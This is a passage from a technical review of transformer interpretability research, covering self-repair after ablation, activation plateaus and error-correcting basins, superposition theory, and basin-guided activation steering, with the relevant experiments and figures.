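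Two layers' updates can oppose each other without feedback, since both could depend on something earlier. To test for feedback, Patrawala and colleagues scaled one layer's update, from zero to twice its normal size, before it reached the next layer. The next layer's opposition grew almost linearly with the scale. When they removed the update, the next layer's output tended to point in the same direction as the missing update, especially in early layers, and so replaced some of it. These results provide the evidence of feedback that the layer-by-layer prediction curves could not. Patrawala and colleagues caution that the replacement may not have the same cause as the ordinary opposition, because a state with no update from the previous layer does not occur in normal use.

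These results are compatible with Csordás and colleagues' finding that layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B are nearly independent of each other, since the opposition occurs mostly in earlier layers. The late MLP responses in other models are harder to reconcile with that finding. One possible explanation is that Csordás and colleagues measured changes in a layer's whole update, and a few neurons can change the correct token's logit considerably while changing only a small fraction of that update.

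A layer opposes the previous layer's update only in some directions. Patrawala and colleagues computed the Jacobian of the next layer's update and examined the fifty directions that carried most of the previous update. Where adjacent layers opposed each other, the responses clustered around −1, meaning the next layer cancelled an added unit completely, and around +0.5, meaning it reinforced the unit by half. Where adjacent layers did not oppose each other, most responses were near 0.

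About 3,000 of the 4,096 directions in the whole space had negative values. These values measure only the part of the response that lies along the disturbance and miss any new difference at right angles to it, so they don't establish that contraction is widespread.

The pattern is learned during pretraining. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through training, began to appear in the middle layers by 21%, and then strengthened and spread. Normalisation may encourage it, because components that can't detect the residual stream's length may add too much, and the next layer then removes the excess. But that would predict uniform trimming, and the pattern also persisted in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, which normalise in different places.

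Patrawala and colleagues suggest a "propose-and-reject" process, in which one layer writes several candidate features and the next uses context to remove those that don't fit. For the token "202" at the end of "1,808,202", the candidates might be features for hundreds, thousands and millions. Some of their observations fit this idea:

- MLPs do most of the opposing, but attention can supply the context that they need.
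- Tokens that depend on context attract more opposition. In Llama 3.1 8B, a line break had 12.4 opposing pairs of layers on average, "sustainability" had 7.6, and the marker at the start of every text had none.
- Each additional 1,000 tokens of context brought about one more opposing pair.

They did not test the hypothesis. To test it, researchers would have to decode what the second layer removes and check whether it was wrong for the context. If it was right as often as wrong, the opposition would be closer to that of a counterweight, which damps indiscriminately.

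### How compensation misleads ablation

Self-repair can give an important component a low ablation score. Rushing and Nanda think this is often tolerable for circuit discovery because a few components matter far more than the rest, so partial repair seldom changes which ones are selected. This argument fails when repair is almost complete, as it is for GPT-2 small's name-copying heads.

The size of the error also depends on the replacement value. On the scale of Ahmad and colleagues, suppose a core neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so the neutral value is 2. Setting the neuron to zero gives λ = −2 on the true statement, which reverses the signal and doubles its strength, and λ = +2 on the false statement, which doubles the signal without reversing it. An experimenter who treats both as removing the neuron is averaging two opposite interventions.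 Mean ablation is closer to neutral on average, but not for every pair.

Low scores don't always indicate self-repair, however. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* constructs cases in which patching any one of several components reverses the model's decision but ablating any one of them does not, even though no other component compensates. For example, suppose two components each add 1 on one prompt and −2 on another, and the sign of the total decides the answer. On the first prompt, the total is 2. Removing one component leaves the other's 1, so the answer stays the same. Patching in that component's output from the second prompt instead gives −2 + 1 = −1, which reverses the answer.

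The same ambiguity affects larger models. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removed the five strongest induction heads from several models and measured how much of the benefit from repeated text disappeared. The loss ranged from 3.6% in GPT-2 large to 63.7%. In Pythia 2.8B, removing a connected group of 443 of the 1,024 heads eliminated 97.1% of the benefit, while removing the same number of other heads eliminated 2.9%. The GPT-2 large result seems to contradict Rushing and Nanda's impression that induction heads are not self-repaired. But the remaining heads might already have been doing enough of the same work to preserve most of the benefit without changing their behavior after the removal.

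Single ablations can also exaggerate importance. *Accordion* (2026) studied a language model that runs some of its layers twice, and removed the second pass of three layers separately and together. For three neighbouring layers, the separate increases in loss added up to 24.65 thousandths of a nat per token, but removing all three passes together raised loss by only 8.07. For three layers spaced four apart, the separate increases added up to 16.32 and the joint increase was 16.49, so the interaction is much stronger between neighbours. This may be because a layer adjusted to its neighbour's output does harm when only the neighbour is removed, but not when both are. *Accordion* notes that the mismatch alone does not identify a mechanism.

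Gong and colleagues prove that some backups can't be detected without removing them together with the main component. A fully dormant backup and an irrelevant head can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same effect when ablated alone. They differ only after the main component is removed. In GPT-2 small, where the backups are partly active, the best standard score from the intact model still ranked a backup above another head only 67% of the time, compared with 94% for their method. On eight models outside the GPT-2 family, adding the heads their method selected improved induction circuits more than adding random heads did. It also improved them more than adding each model's next-strongest induction heads on five of the eight.

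### Feedback without an attractor

Self-repair gives the dynamical description some support, because later layers respond to a disturbance, often through many small contributions. But the best quantitative account so far assigns a slope to each of a set of named units, which makes it a circuit with measured connection strengths. A Jacobian contains those same strengths, so the two descriptions largely coincide here.

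The looser dynamical accounts explain compensation less well. *Momentum Attention* (2026) explains the Hydra effect by analogy with a fluid whose total flow is conserved, so that blocking one pipe sends more through the others. If the analogy held exactly, compensation would be complete, but McGrath and colleagues measured about 70%, and Rushing and Nanda found large differences from token to token. The analogy also assumes that each layer preserves volume, which conflicts with general contraction because a volume-preserving map can shrink some directions only by stretching others.

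Models seem to recover less well from damage to early layers than from damage to later ones. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers had large total effects even though those layers had almost no direct effect on the logits. Balef and colleagues' tabular models recovered from the removal of later layers but not early ones. These results are evidence against an attractor shared by all layers. If there were one, models should recover best from early damage, because more layers remain to correct it. Early layers probably supply information that later ones need and cannot reconstruct.

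Overcorrection alone does not rule out convergence, since the map x → −x/2 overshoots zero at every step and still converges to it. The variation in repair across tokens is harder to reconcile with convergence, because no single rate of contraction produces almost no repair on one token and more than full repair on the next. A separate Jacobian for each prompt could accommodate these differences, but it would have to predict the repair before anyone measured it.

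Even when the correct token's logit recovers, the rest of the residual stream may still differ from its state without the ablation. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair in terms of that logit, which reflects only one of the residual stream's hundreds or thousands of directions. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their compensating attention layer may have replaced the missing features or only their effect on the logits. Comparing the whole residual stream with and without the ablation, before and after that layer, would help distinguish these possibilities.

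## Stable regions around a model's normal internal states

Removing a component displaces the residual stream by whatever that component would have written. Overwriting the state itself lets researchers choose the direction and size of the disturbance. When they do this in an early layer, the output often hardly changes until the disturbance reaches a certain size, and then it changes abruptly. Researchers call the range before this abrupt change an activation plateau. It resembles a basin, since many starting states lead to nearly the same result.

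### Mixing two states

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, used pairs of prompts that differ only in the last token, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". The experiment has four steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the last token's residual stream after the first layer. Call the two states A and B.
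2. Mix them into a new state, A + α(B − A), where α runs from 0 to 1.
3. Run the model on the first prompt again with the mixture in place of A, and let all later layers respond.
4. Measure how far the last token's final state lies from its final state in the normal run, and divide by the distance at α = 1.

The resulting curve starts at 0 and ends at 1. It would be a straight line if later components were frozen at their saved outputs. Any bend therefore comes from how those components respond, so dilution alone can't produce a plateau on this measure.

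Along the path between the "very" and "in" prompts in the 24-layer Qwen2-0.5B, the final state stayed close to that of the first prompt, jumped partway, and then stayed close to that of the second. Between two prompts that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed almost linearly. Janiak and colleagues conclude that dissimilar prompts occupy separate stable regions and that similar prompts probably share one.

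The evidence that these regions follow meaning is weak. Among random pairs of book excerpts, the pairs with the gentlest curves consistently ended in the same token, while those with the steepest curves ended in different tokens. After a single layer, a token's state probably contains little information about its context, so the regions may reflect the last token as much as the prompt's meaning.

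The plateaus are more clearly linked to training. Untrained OLMo models gave nearly straight lines, and the steps became sharper as training went on. Skip connections and normalisation are present before training, so they can't explain the plateaus by themselves. Janiak and colleagues also found sharper steps in larger models, testing up to 7 billion parameters. They saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma, although later work found plateaus in Gemma 2 9B.

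A stable region is much larger than the region associated with any single neuron. Each neuron in a Qwen2 MLP has a gate, a number that multiplies its signal, and the neuron contributes little when the gate is negative. In the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of the 4,864 gates had opposite signs at the two ends of a path that typically crossed only one boundary between stable regions. This count compares only the ends of the path, so it doesn't show how many gates flip at the boundary.

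### Real and artificial states

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, tested whether GPT-2 small has plateaus, ranges where a disturbance barely changes the output, around any internal state or only around states from real text. They rotated states in random directions while keeping their length constant. For states from real text, the output probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, but artificial states drawn from a normal distribution had no such plateau.

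Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built more realistic artificial states in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. They used a sparse autoencoder, which learns to describe each state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Their best method replaced the directions in a real state with others that had similar angles to one another, and matched how often the strongest direction occurs in text.

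These artificial states behaved much like real ones as targets, but less so as starting points. When the researchers moved a real state in small steps towards a target, the final state changed fastest after an average of 41.1 steps if the target was real, 43.5 if it came from the best recipe, and 52.5 if it was random. When they started from artificial states instead, the plateaus were less pronounced than those around real states, so having roughly the right components is evidently not enough to give a state a full plateau.

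### Many layers of MLPs

In October 2025, researchers repeated the mixing experiment in GPT-2 Large, a 36-layer model, to find out where the plateaus come from. They measured the mixture's relative position after every layer and found that each layer made the plateaus flatter and the boundary between them sharper.

They then held the attention outputs in every layer at their averages over all the mixtures, so that these outputs could not respond to the mixing. The curves hardly changed, but the plateaus vanished when they did the same to the MLP outputs. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* likewise attributes error correction mainly to the MLPs. Attention could have been responsible, because it can produce plateaus too. For example, once one token's attention score is far above the others, raising it further changes almost nothing.

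Plateaus also appeared in a version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm, the model's form of normalisation, so they don't depend on normalisation being present when the model runs. However, that version began as an ordinary GPT-2 Large and was trained further after LayerNorm was removed, so a model trained without LayerNorm from the start might behave differently.

A simple calculation shows how many gentle layers can produce a sharp boundary. Let r be the state's position between the two unmixed states, and suppose that each layer applies

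r → 3r² − 2r³

This map moves positions below 0.5 towards 0 and positions above 0.5 towards 1.

| Layers applied | Start at 0.3 | Start at 0.4 | Start at 0.5 | Slope at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 5.1 |

No single layer has a slope above 1.5, but four layers together have a slope of about 5. The layers need not share a map, but they must stretch the same part of the path, or one layer would flatten the boundary that another had sharpened. In GPT-2 Large, the MLP Jacobians were largest at the boundary, and the neurons switched on and off more densely there, fairly consistently across layers.

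This explanation uses both circuit and dynamical vocabulary. The freezing experiment identifies the type of component responsible, but "the MLPs" means 36 blocks, and nobody narrowed the effect down to a few blocks or neurons. The dynamical part explains how the blocks' effects combine, and it implies that plateau sharpness should depend mainly on the number of layers between the mixing and the measurement. When both points were moved through the model with the gap between them fixed, plateaus appeared at every depth. They were sharper with larger gaps, although early layers had a stronger effect than late ones.

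The dynamical account therefore roughly predicted something that a list of MLPs would not have. A stricter test would measure how much each layer sharpens the boundary by itself and use those values to predict the curve for the whole stack.

### Why superposition might need error correction

One theory predicts plateaus from superposition, in which models may store more features than the residual stream has dimensions. The features' directions can't all be perpendicular, so they overlap slightly, and reading one feature picks up traces of others. This error is called interference. If ten other active features each overlap with the one being read by 0.05, the reading can be off by as much as 0.5.

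*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that compute with features stored in this way. Its basic example is a single MLP layer that computes whether both features in each possible pair are present. The layer needs far fewer neurons than there are pairs, but its outputs contain small errors. In a stack of such layers, the errors can grow exponentially. If they grew by 50% at each layer, an error of 0.02 would exceed 1 after ten layers, and the network's outputs would no longer distinguish a present feature from an absent one.

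Their solution is to put an error-correcting layer after each computing layer. The correcting layer reads each feature and adds 1 or −1 to a random set of neurons for every feature that is present. It then rounds each neuron's value towards the nearest whole number. Between 0 and 1, the rounding function is

round(x) = 3 · [ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3)]

where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones alone. A value of 0.2 becomes 0, a value of 0.8 becomes 1, and 0.5 stays at 0.5. The function is flat near 0 and near 1 and steep in between, like the curves from the mixing experiment. It can go wrong when three or more active features write to the same neuron, because the full function stops at 2 and −2. This is rare if only a few features are active at once.

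*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) also identifies accumulating error as an obstacle to depth and constructs networks that eliminate this error. It proves that, for the tasks it studies, a network with n neurons can compute at most a constant times n²/log n features, whereas the number of features it can store can grow exponentially with n.

Both papers analyse idealised networks whose features are either present or absent. They show that deep computation in superposition is possible with error correction, but not that trained transformers work this way. Hänni and colleagues call the plateaus in GPT-2 only "weak evidence" for such a mechanism.

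### Single features against mixtures

The theory also predicts, more specifically, that the model will tolerate a push spread over two feature directions better than an equally strong push along one of them. This is because the model should suppress interference, which consists of small amounts of many features, but let through a real signal, which is a large amount of one feature.

An early attempt to find such special directions had a problem with its baseline. Heimersheim and Mendel had found that pushing a state towards another real state changed GPT-2 small's output sooner than pushing it towards a random one. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, pointed out that both directions were differences of the form "target minus original", so both pushes also removed part of the original state. When they instead used the difference between two states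 other than the original, the gap between real and random directions nearly vanished. Heimersheim added a note to the earlier report expressing less confidence in the result on directions, but did not withdraw the finding that real states have plateaus.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, avoid this problem by rotating the state towards directions perpendicular to it. At a given angle, every rotation removes the same amount of the original state. They rotate the state at layer 2 and record the angle at which a late layer's state has moved by more than a set threshold. They do this for two directions separately and then for mixtures of the two, and fit the results with the equation

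(x/x₁)^p + (y/y₁)^p = 1

Here x and y are the parts of the push along the two directions when the plateau ends, and x₁ and y₁ are the pushes that end it along each direction alone. The equation describes a superellipse. With p = 2 it is an ordinary ellipse, and as p grows it bulges towards a rectangle. If the two directions are equally sensitive, p determines how much stronger an even mixture has to be:

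| Exponent p | Push needed for an even mixture, relative to one direction |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 2.3 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 1.12 |
| Unlimited | 1.41 |

In the unlimited case, each direction has its own threshold, and the plateau ends only when the push along one direction reaches that direction's threshold on its own.

With p = 2, the model can't be more sensitive to all of its feature directions than to their mixtures, because its response depends on a weighted sum of squares, w₁x² + w₂y². If the weights are equal, the model is equally sensitive to every direction in the plane. If they are 4 and 1, a push of length 1 gives 4 along the first feature direction, 1 along the second and 2.5 along an even mixture, so the mixture has more effect than the weaker feature. In the full space, such a sum can single out at most as many independent directions as there are dimensions, which is too few for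 superposition. With p = 4 and equal weights, the same push gives 1 along either feature direction and 0.5 along an even mixture.

The Jacobian alone also gives p = 2, because it predicts a change J·v for a push v, and the squared length of J·v is a weighted sum of squares along suitable axes. An exponent above 2 therefore indicates that the Jacobian at the undisturbed state doesn't fully capture the response to larger pushes. A linear model could still produce the bulge for one pair of directions if their later effects partly cancel. But reversing one of the directions would then turn the bulge into a dent, so such cancellation is unlikely to explain a consistent bulge across hundreds of pairs.

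Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested three kinds of candidate features in Gemma 2 9B. Contrastive directions are average differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". MELBO directions come from a search for perturbations that have large effects on later layers. The third kind comes from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. The controls were random directions, the principal components along which states vary most, and average differences between unrelated prompts. The last control is the strictest because it differs from the contrastive directions only in lacking a shared concept.

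| Type of direction | Median p | Mean p (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.30 | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.19 | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) |
| MELBO | 2.16 | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) |
| Unrelated prompts | 2.02 | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) |
| Random | 2.02 | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) |
| Principal components | 1.97 | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) |

The contrastive result held in five other models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3-1.7B, and when the researchers changed the layers, the threshold and the measure of response. Across all these variations, the median exponent for contrastive directions stayed between 2.11 and 2.50. As the researchers rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones, the exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.

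The effect is consistent but small: at the median exponent of 2.3, an even mixture needs a push only about 5% stronger than a single direction does. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true exponent is probably higher, because their candidates only approximate the features that the model uses. They support this with an artificial network of 1,024 neurons that removes noise from between 4,096 and 16,384 known features. The exponent was 3 to 3.4 for the true features, but only 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. The network differs greatly from a language model, so the exact numbers are weak evidence about language models, but the result shows that imprecise candidates can make the effect look smaller than it is.

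These results count against the simplest picture of a basin, in which later layers pull the state back equally from every direction. The plateau's shape depends on particular directions, so describing it requires identifying them. But a high exponent is not enough to identify a feature. In preliminary experiments, a search for the directions with the highest exponents also found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

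### Can correct behaviour explain plateaus?

A reader commenting on Heimersheim and Mendel's report argued that plateaus and sensitive directions can be explained without superposition. Small changes to a prompt usually don't change the right answer. For instance, giving a model different worked examples before the same question produces slightly different states that call for the same response. A model that performs well must therefore be stable around the states it normally reaches, but training doesn't require it to be stable around artificial ones.

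The reader also assumed that the model reads information along particular directions. In GPT-2 small, whose states have 768 entries, a random push of length 10 would typically change the value read along one of these directions by only about 0.36, while a push of the same length along that direction would change it by 10.

This reply explains why training would favour stability, but not how a model achieves it. Linear reading makes the response to a random push weak, but the response still grows in proportion to the push instead of staying flat and then jumping. Heimersheim answered that some form of error correction was still required, though not necessarily the one that the theory of superposition describes. Heimersheim had also disturbed the twelfth layer instead of the second, and the difference between pushes towards real and random states disappeared. That difference therefore arose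 in the layers between, not in the conversion of the final state into probabilities.

The later exponents don't establish the stronger claim about superposition either, because a model with fewer features than dimensions could also give each feature its own threshold, which would put its exponent above 2. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim offer another explanation, in which real states lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the full space, and later layers move disturbed states back onto it. The exponents are good evidence that models treat some directions differently from mixtures of those directions, but weaker evidence about why.

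### Removing an error or ignoring it

A flat output can mean that later layers removed the disturbance, or that they left it in the residual stream and didn't respond to it. Only removal is error correction in the sense of contraction. Suppose A and B start 10 units apart and later layers increase this distance to 100. A mixture 30% of the way from A to B starts 3 units from A. Its final distance from A is 0 if later layers remove the disturbance and 3 if they leave it unchanged, but 3 is only 3% of 100, so the curve looks almost flat even in the second case.

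Freezing the MLPs can't distinguish removal from ignoring. It would also prevent the growth from 10 to 100 that makes the leftover 3 units look small, so the plateau would vanish in both cases. The superellipse test has the same limitation, because its threshold is half of a maximum response. To tell the two apart, researchers need to track the length of the difference from layer to layer without dividing it by the distance between A and B.

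The theory of superposition doesn't settle the question for transformers, because the networks in Hänni and colleagues' proofs have no skip connections. Each correcting layer in those networks removes the error by replacing the old state with a rounded one. In a transformer, the skip connection carries the error forward unless an MLP's output cancels it. The MLP can also write a clean copy of the features in other directions for later layers to read instead of the original.

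Other experiments give some evidence that models remove disturbances rather than just ignore them. Patrawala and colleagues found layers that write in the opposite direction to part of the previous layer's output. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, artificial states inserted into Llama 3.1 8B became more like real ones as they passed through more layers, judging by how much each layer lengthened them. If the model had ignored what was unusual about these states, later layers would probably have continued to treat them differently. This shows that the model makes unusual states more normal, but not that a disturbed state returns to the one its prompt would have produced, because an artificial state has no undisturbed version to return to.

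## Steering as movement between basins

If a model's normal states sit in separate stable regions, or basins, a push that changes its behaviour has to move the state from one basin to another. This suggests that the push should go just far enough to reach the middle of the next basin. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues tested this idea in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (October 2026). Their test is the clearest case in which basin language led to a prediction that could have failed.

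### The circular probe

The probe takes a residual-stream vector x and rotates it without changing its length:

γ(θ) = ‖x‖ · (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

Here x̂ is x scaled to length 1, u is a direction at right angles to it, and θ is the angle of rotation. At 0° the state is the original one, at 90° it has no component along x, and at 180° it points the opposite way. Finlayson and colleagues run the points of this circle through one or more layers and measure norm growth, which is the length of the output divided by the length of the input, and speed, which is how far the output moves per unit of rotation.

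The probe moves states along circles because moving them along a straight line eventually gives them very large norms. Normalisation makes a layer's update to such a state nearly constant, so the probe would reveal nothing about the layer.

A basin is a stretch of the circle where the output's speed is low relative to the rest of the circle, and a barrier is a peak in speed between two basins. If the angle is in radians, the input moves at a speed of ‖x‖, so the layers bring neighbouring states on the circle closer together only where the output moves more slowly than that. Suppose a state has length 10, and the output's speed is 15 in the basin and 40 at the barrier. The layers then multiply distances by 1.5 in the basin and by 4 at the barrier, so neighbouring states move apart in both places. These "attracting basins" are therefore not attractors in the strict sense, and later layers may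 treat the same region differently.

In several experiments, the researchers also removed the context to isolate the contribution of the MLPs, leaving only the token under study and the marker that begins every text. Norm-growth profiles looked similar with the context restored.

### Real states and their imitations

Finlayson and colleagues tested whether states from real text are special by comparing them with three kinds of artificial state in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. The crudest has a random direction and a realistic length. A shuffled state takes each entry from a different real state. A Gaussian state comes from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real states, so it is the hardest of the three to recognise as artificial.

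Norm growth is modest around a real state and rises steeply once the rotation is large enough. Shuffled and Gaussian states lie in the same low-growth region, but real ones often sit on a small bump inside it, where growth is slightly higher than at nearby angles. At the best layer, a threshold on norm growth separates real states from Gaussian ones with an AUROC of 0.965 in Qwen, 0.983 in Llama and 0.997 in OLMo. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen real state gets a higher value than a randomly chosen Gaussian one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Other layers did worse, and the score in Qwen's last layer was 0.478, about chance.

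At many layers the artificial states become shorter, which dilution cannot explain. Even an update at right angles to a state lengthens it. For example, a state of length 10 that receives a perpendicular update of length 3 ends with length 10.4. An update of that size would shorten the state only if the cosine between them were below −0.15. Random updates would almost never reach that, so the layers must be subtracting part of the state.

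Real and artificial states differ when the circle passes through two states and is followed through several layers, but the speed of a single layer's output does not separate them. A barrier usually lies between two real states, while two artificial states tend to share one basin. Across the three models, barrier height distinguished pairs of real states from pairs of artificial ones with an AUROC between 0.938 and 0.996.

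This is good evidence that the layers treat real states differently from matched imitations, which are a strong baseline, but it is weaker evidence about why. If a model's outputs are steady around each of two real states but differ between them, the output has to change quickly somewhere in between, whatever produces the steadiness. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim caution that plateaus, too, could reflect learned robustness rather than error correction.

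### Basins for refusal and for languages

Steering vectors give the probe a meaningful direction to rotate in. Researchers often make one by averaging the states from each of two sets of texts and subtracting one average from the other. Finlayson and colleagues built a refusal vector for Llama 3 8B Instruct from harmful and harmless requests. Along this direction, many tokens of the model's responses had two basins, one containing states from refusals and the other containing states from helpful answers.

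The researchers then asked the model why the sky is blue and pushed only the first token of its response into the refusal basin. The model refused, and the states of the following tokens tended to lie in the refusal basin without further steering. The usual method applies a weaker push to every token.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, found that steering over a short span, sometimes a single token, often kept much of the effect of continuous steering across four models and five tasks. This result does not require basins. Zhu and Zhu explain it through attention: later tokens attend to the altered vector, much as they would to an extra word in the prompt, and to the words the model has already produced. They prove that, under certain conditions and with the rest of the context held fixed, changing one token's vector can give an attention head exactly the same output as adding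 a prompt token. A response that has begun with a refusal would also be likely to continue as one. The refusal experiment therefore shows that pushing the state into the basin is enough to steer the response, but not that later states stay there because something attracts them.

Languages are a cleaner test because the script of the next token usually shows which language the model is producing. At layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers averaged the states from Wikipedia articles in English, Chinese and Greek, and used the differences between the averages as steering vectors. When they rotated states in the Chinese and Greek directions at once, they found three basins, one for each language. The English basin was the largest, which fits the dominance of English in the training data. This part of the evidence is visual and comes from six example documents.

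They also recorded the model's top token at each angle between English and Chinese, with the context removed. States in the first basin produced English tokens and states in the second produced Chinese ones, so the boundaries found from speed alone matched the change in output language.

### A rule for how hard to push

Ordinary steering adds the same multiple of the vector to every state. If basins matter, this should overshoot for some states and undershoot for others. Finlayson and colleagues predicted that steering would work better if it landed each state at the point of lowest speed in the next basin. Their procedure for moving an English token towards Chinese is:

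1. Measure the speed as the state rotates in the steering direction, and find the basin that the state is already in.
2. Choose the strength that takes the state to the deepest speed minimum on the Chinese side, up to a maximum strength.
3. If the only other minimum lies on the opposite side, leave the state alone. This often happens when the model is already writing Chinese.
4. If there is no other minimum on either side, fall back on the best fixed strength. Fewer than 0.5% of tokens needed this.

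The paper calls the method parameter-free, which is slightly generous given the cap on strength and the tuned fallback. However, the rule uses only how quickly the layers' output moves. It never checks which language a given strength would produce, which would be an obvious form of cheating.

For comparison, the researchers tuned a fixed strength on 1,000 tokens of English Wikipedia. They also included an oracle, which for each token picks the strength that leaves the least non-Chinese output. They tested all the methods on 10,000 new Wikipedia tokens and 10,000 tokens of other web text. The table gives the share of top tokens in each category. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, belong to no particular language.

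| Steering strength | Non-Chinese, Wikipedia | Non-Chinese, other web text | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, other web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 17.16% | 18.74% | 59.23% | 58.61% |
| Fixed, tuned | 11.18% | 8.18% | 68.07% | 74.81% |
| Basin-guided | 10.55% | 6.61% | 69.10% | 77.94% |
| Oracle | 4.43% | 3.92% | 79.13% | 82.36% |

On other web text, the basin rule reduced non-Chinese outputs by 1.57 percentage points and raised Chinese outputs by 3.13 points compared with the tuned strength. These changes closed 37% and 41% of the gap between the tuned strength and the oracle, respectively. On Wikipedia, the rule closed only about 9% of the gap on either measure. The total probability that the model gave to non-Chinese tokens also fell more on other web text (from 10.43% to 9.17%) than on Wikipedia (from 13.82% to 12.81%). All of these improvements were statistically significant.

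The oracle does not reach zero because some states, mostly those partway through an English word, lead to English at any steering strength. The larger gain outside Wikipedia suggests that the basin rule adapts to new text better than a fixed strength does. But the fixed strength may also have been wrong for that text, and retuning it on a thousand of the new tokens might recover some of the difference.

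This result meets the first of the four tests for a dynamical description, because the researchers derived the landing point from the basin hypothesis and then tried it on new tokens. The hypothesis predicted which method would work best, but not by how much. The result only partly meets the second test, because the basins determined how strongly to steer, but the direction was a difference of averages that can be computed without the basin hypothesis.

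### Rivals that also adapt

The experiment does not complete the third test, a comparison with simpler accounts. Apart from the oracle, the basin rule was the only method tested that chose a strength for each token. Its advantage may therefore come from adapting the strength to each token rather than from landing in a basin.

Even the length of the state could matter. If a steering vector v is at right angles to a state x, adding α·v turns the state by an angle θ, where

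tan θ = α‖v‖ / ‖x‖

A push of length 10 turns a state of length 10 by 45°, but a state of length 20 by only 27°. A rule that turned every state by the same angle would correct this difference without measuring any speeds. COAST, one of the steering methods that Zhu and Zhu use, is close to such a rule. It rotates the state, without changing its length, until the state has a chosen cosine with the steering vector.

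Other rivals use a linear probe, a simple classifier or predictor trained on the model's states. Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, train a probe to predict how wrong the model's answer will be. If the probe's weights are w and the highest acceptable error is τ, their method makes the smallest change that brings the prediction w·h down to τ:

change to h = (τ − w·h) / ‖w‖² · w, if w·h is above τ

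With τ at 0.2 and w of length 1, a state with a predicted error of 0.9 gets a push of 0.7, one at 0.5 gets a push of 0.3, and one at 0.1 gets none. A probe that predicts non-Chinese output would give a similar formula for language steering. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando, Suau and colleagues, 2025) also adjusts the strength for each token and intervenes strongly only when it detects the behaviour it is meant to prevent. Finlayson and colleagues cite both methods but did not include them in the test.

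*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) adds a theoretical reason to adapt the steering strength, one that doesn't depend on basins. It analyses a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly and converts each state into logits with a single matrix. Steering this model multiplies each token's probability by exp(α·M), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Here α is the steering strength, and M measures how much more likely the token is in texts about the target concept than in the contrast texts. As α increases, most tokens that belong to the concept first gain probability and then lose it to tokens with a higher M.

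The peak depends on the context. Suppose an English token has M = 0, a common Chinese token has M = 2 and a rare Chinese token has M = 3:

| Starting probabilities (English, common Chinese, rare Chinese) | Strength at which the common Chinese token peaks |
|---|---|
| 90%, 9.9%, 0.1% | 2.5 |
| 99%, 0.99%, 0.01% | 3.3 |

The probability of Chinese starts out a tenth as high in the second context as in the first, so the same token needs a stronger push. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also found the predicted rise and fall in real language models. They prove that, in a transformer, extreme steering strengths make the output depend on the steering vector alone, because normalisation leaves almost nothing of the original state. Overshooting can therefore be explained without a boundary between basins. But their theory does not give a formula for the best strength on each prompt, whereas the basin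 rule specifies a point that an experimenter can find.

The fourth test requires baselines. The artificial states provide them for the geometry, though only in trained models. The steering rule still has no baseline. A simple control would be to shuffle the rule's steering strengths across tokens. If steering worked equally well, the gain would come from the overall spread of strengths rather than from matching each state to its basin.

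### What a circuit would have to contain

The most detailed circuit account of steering concerns refusal. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) patched between steered and unsteered runs in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Between 8% and 11% of the connections after the steering layer were enough to recover 85% of the steering effect. In two of the models, they also compared steering vectors from three methods. The vectors pointed in fairly different directions, but their circuits overlapped by roughly 90% or more.

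They also found that freezing every head's attention weights at their unsteered values made steering only 8.8% less effective on average. Freezing the information that the heads copy reduced its effectiveness by 64%, and keeping the vector out of the MLPs' direct input reduced it by 45%. A steering vector for refusal therefore changes the information that heads copy much more than which tokens they attend to.

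These results explain how a push spreads through later layers, which the basin account does not cover. They do not show how strong the push should be. Cheng and colleagues averaged each connection's influence over a range of strengths up to full strength, which hides the point where the response levels off, and they did not examine the MLPs closely.

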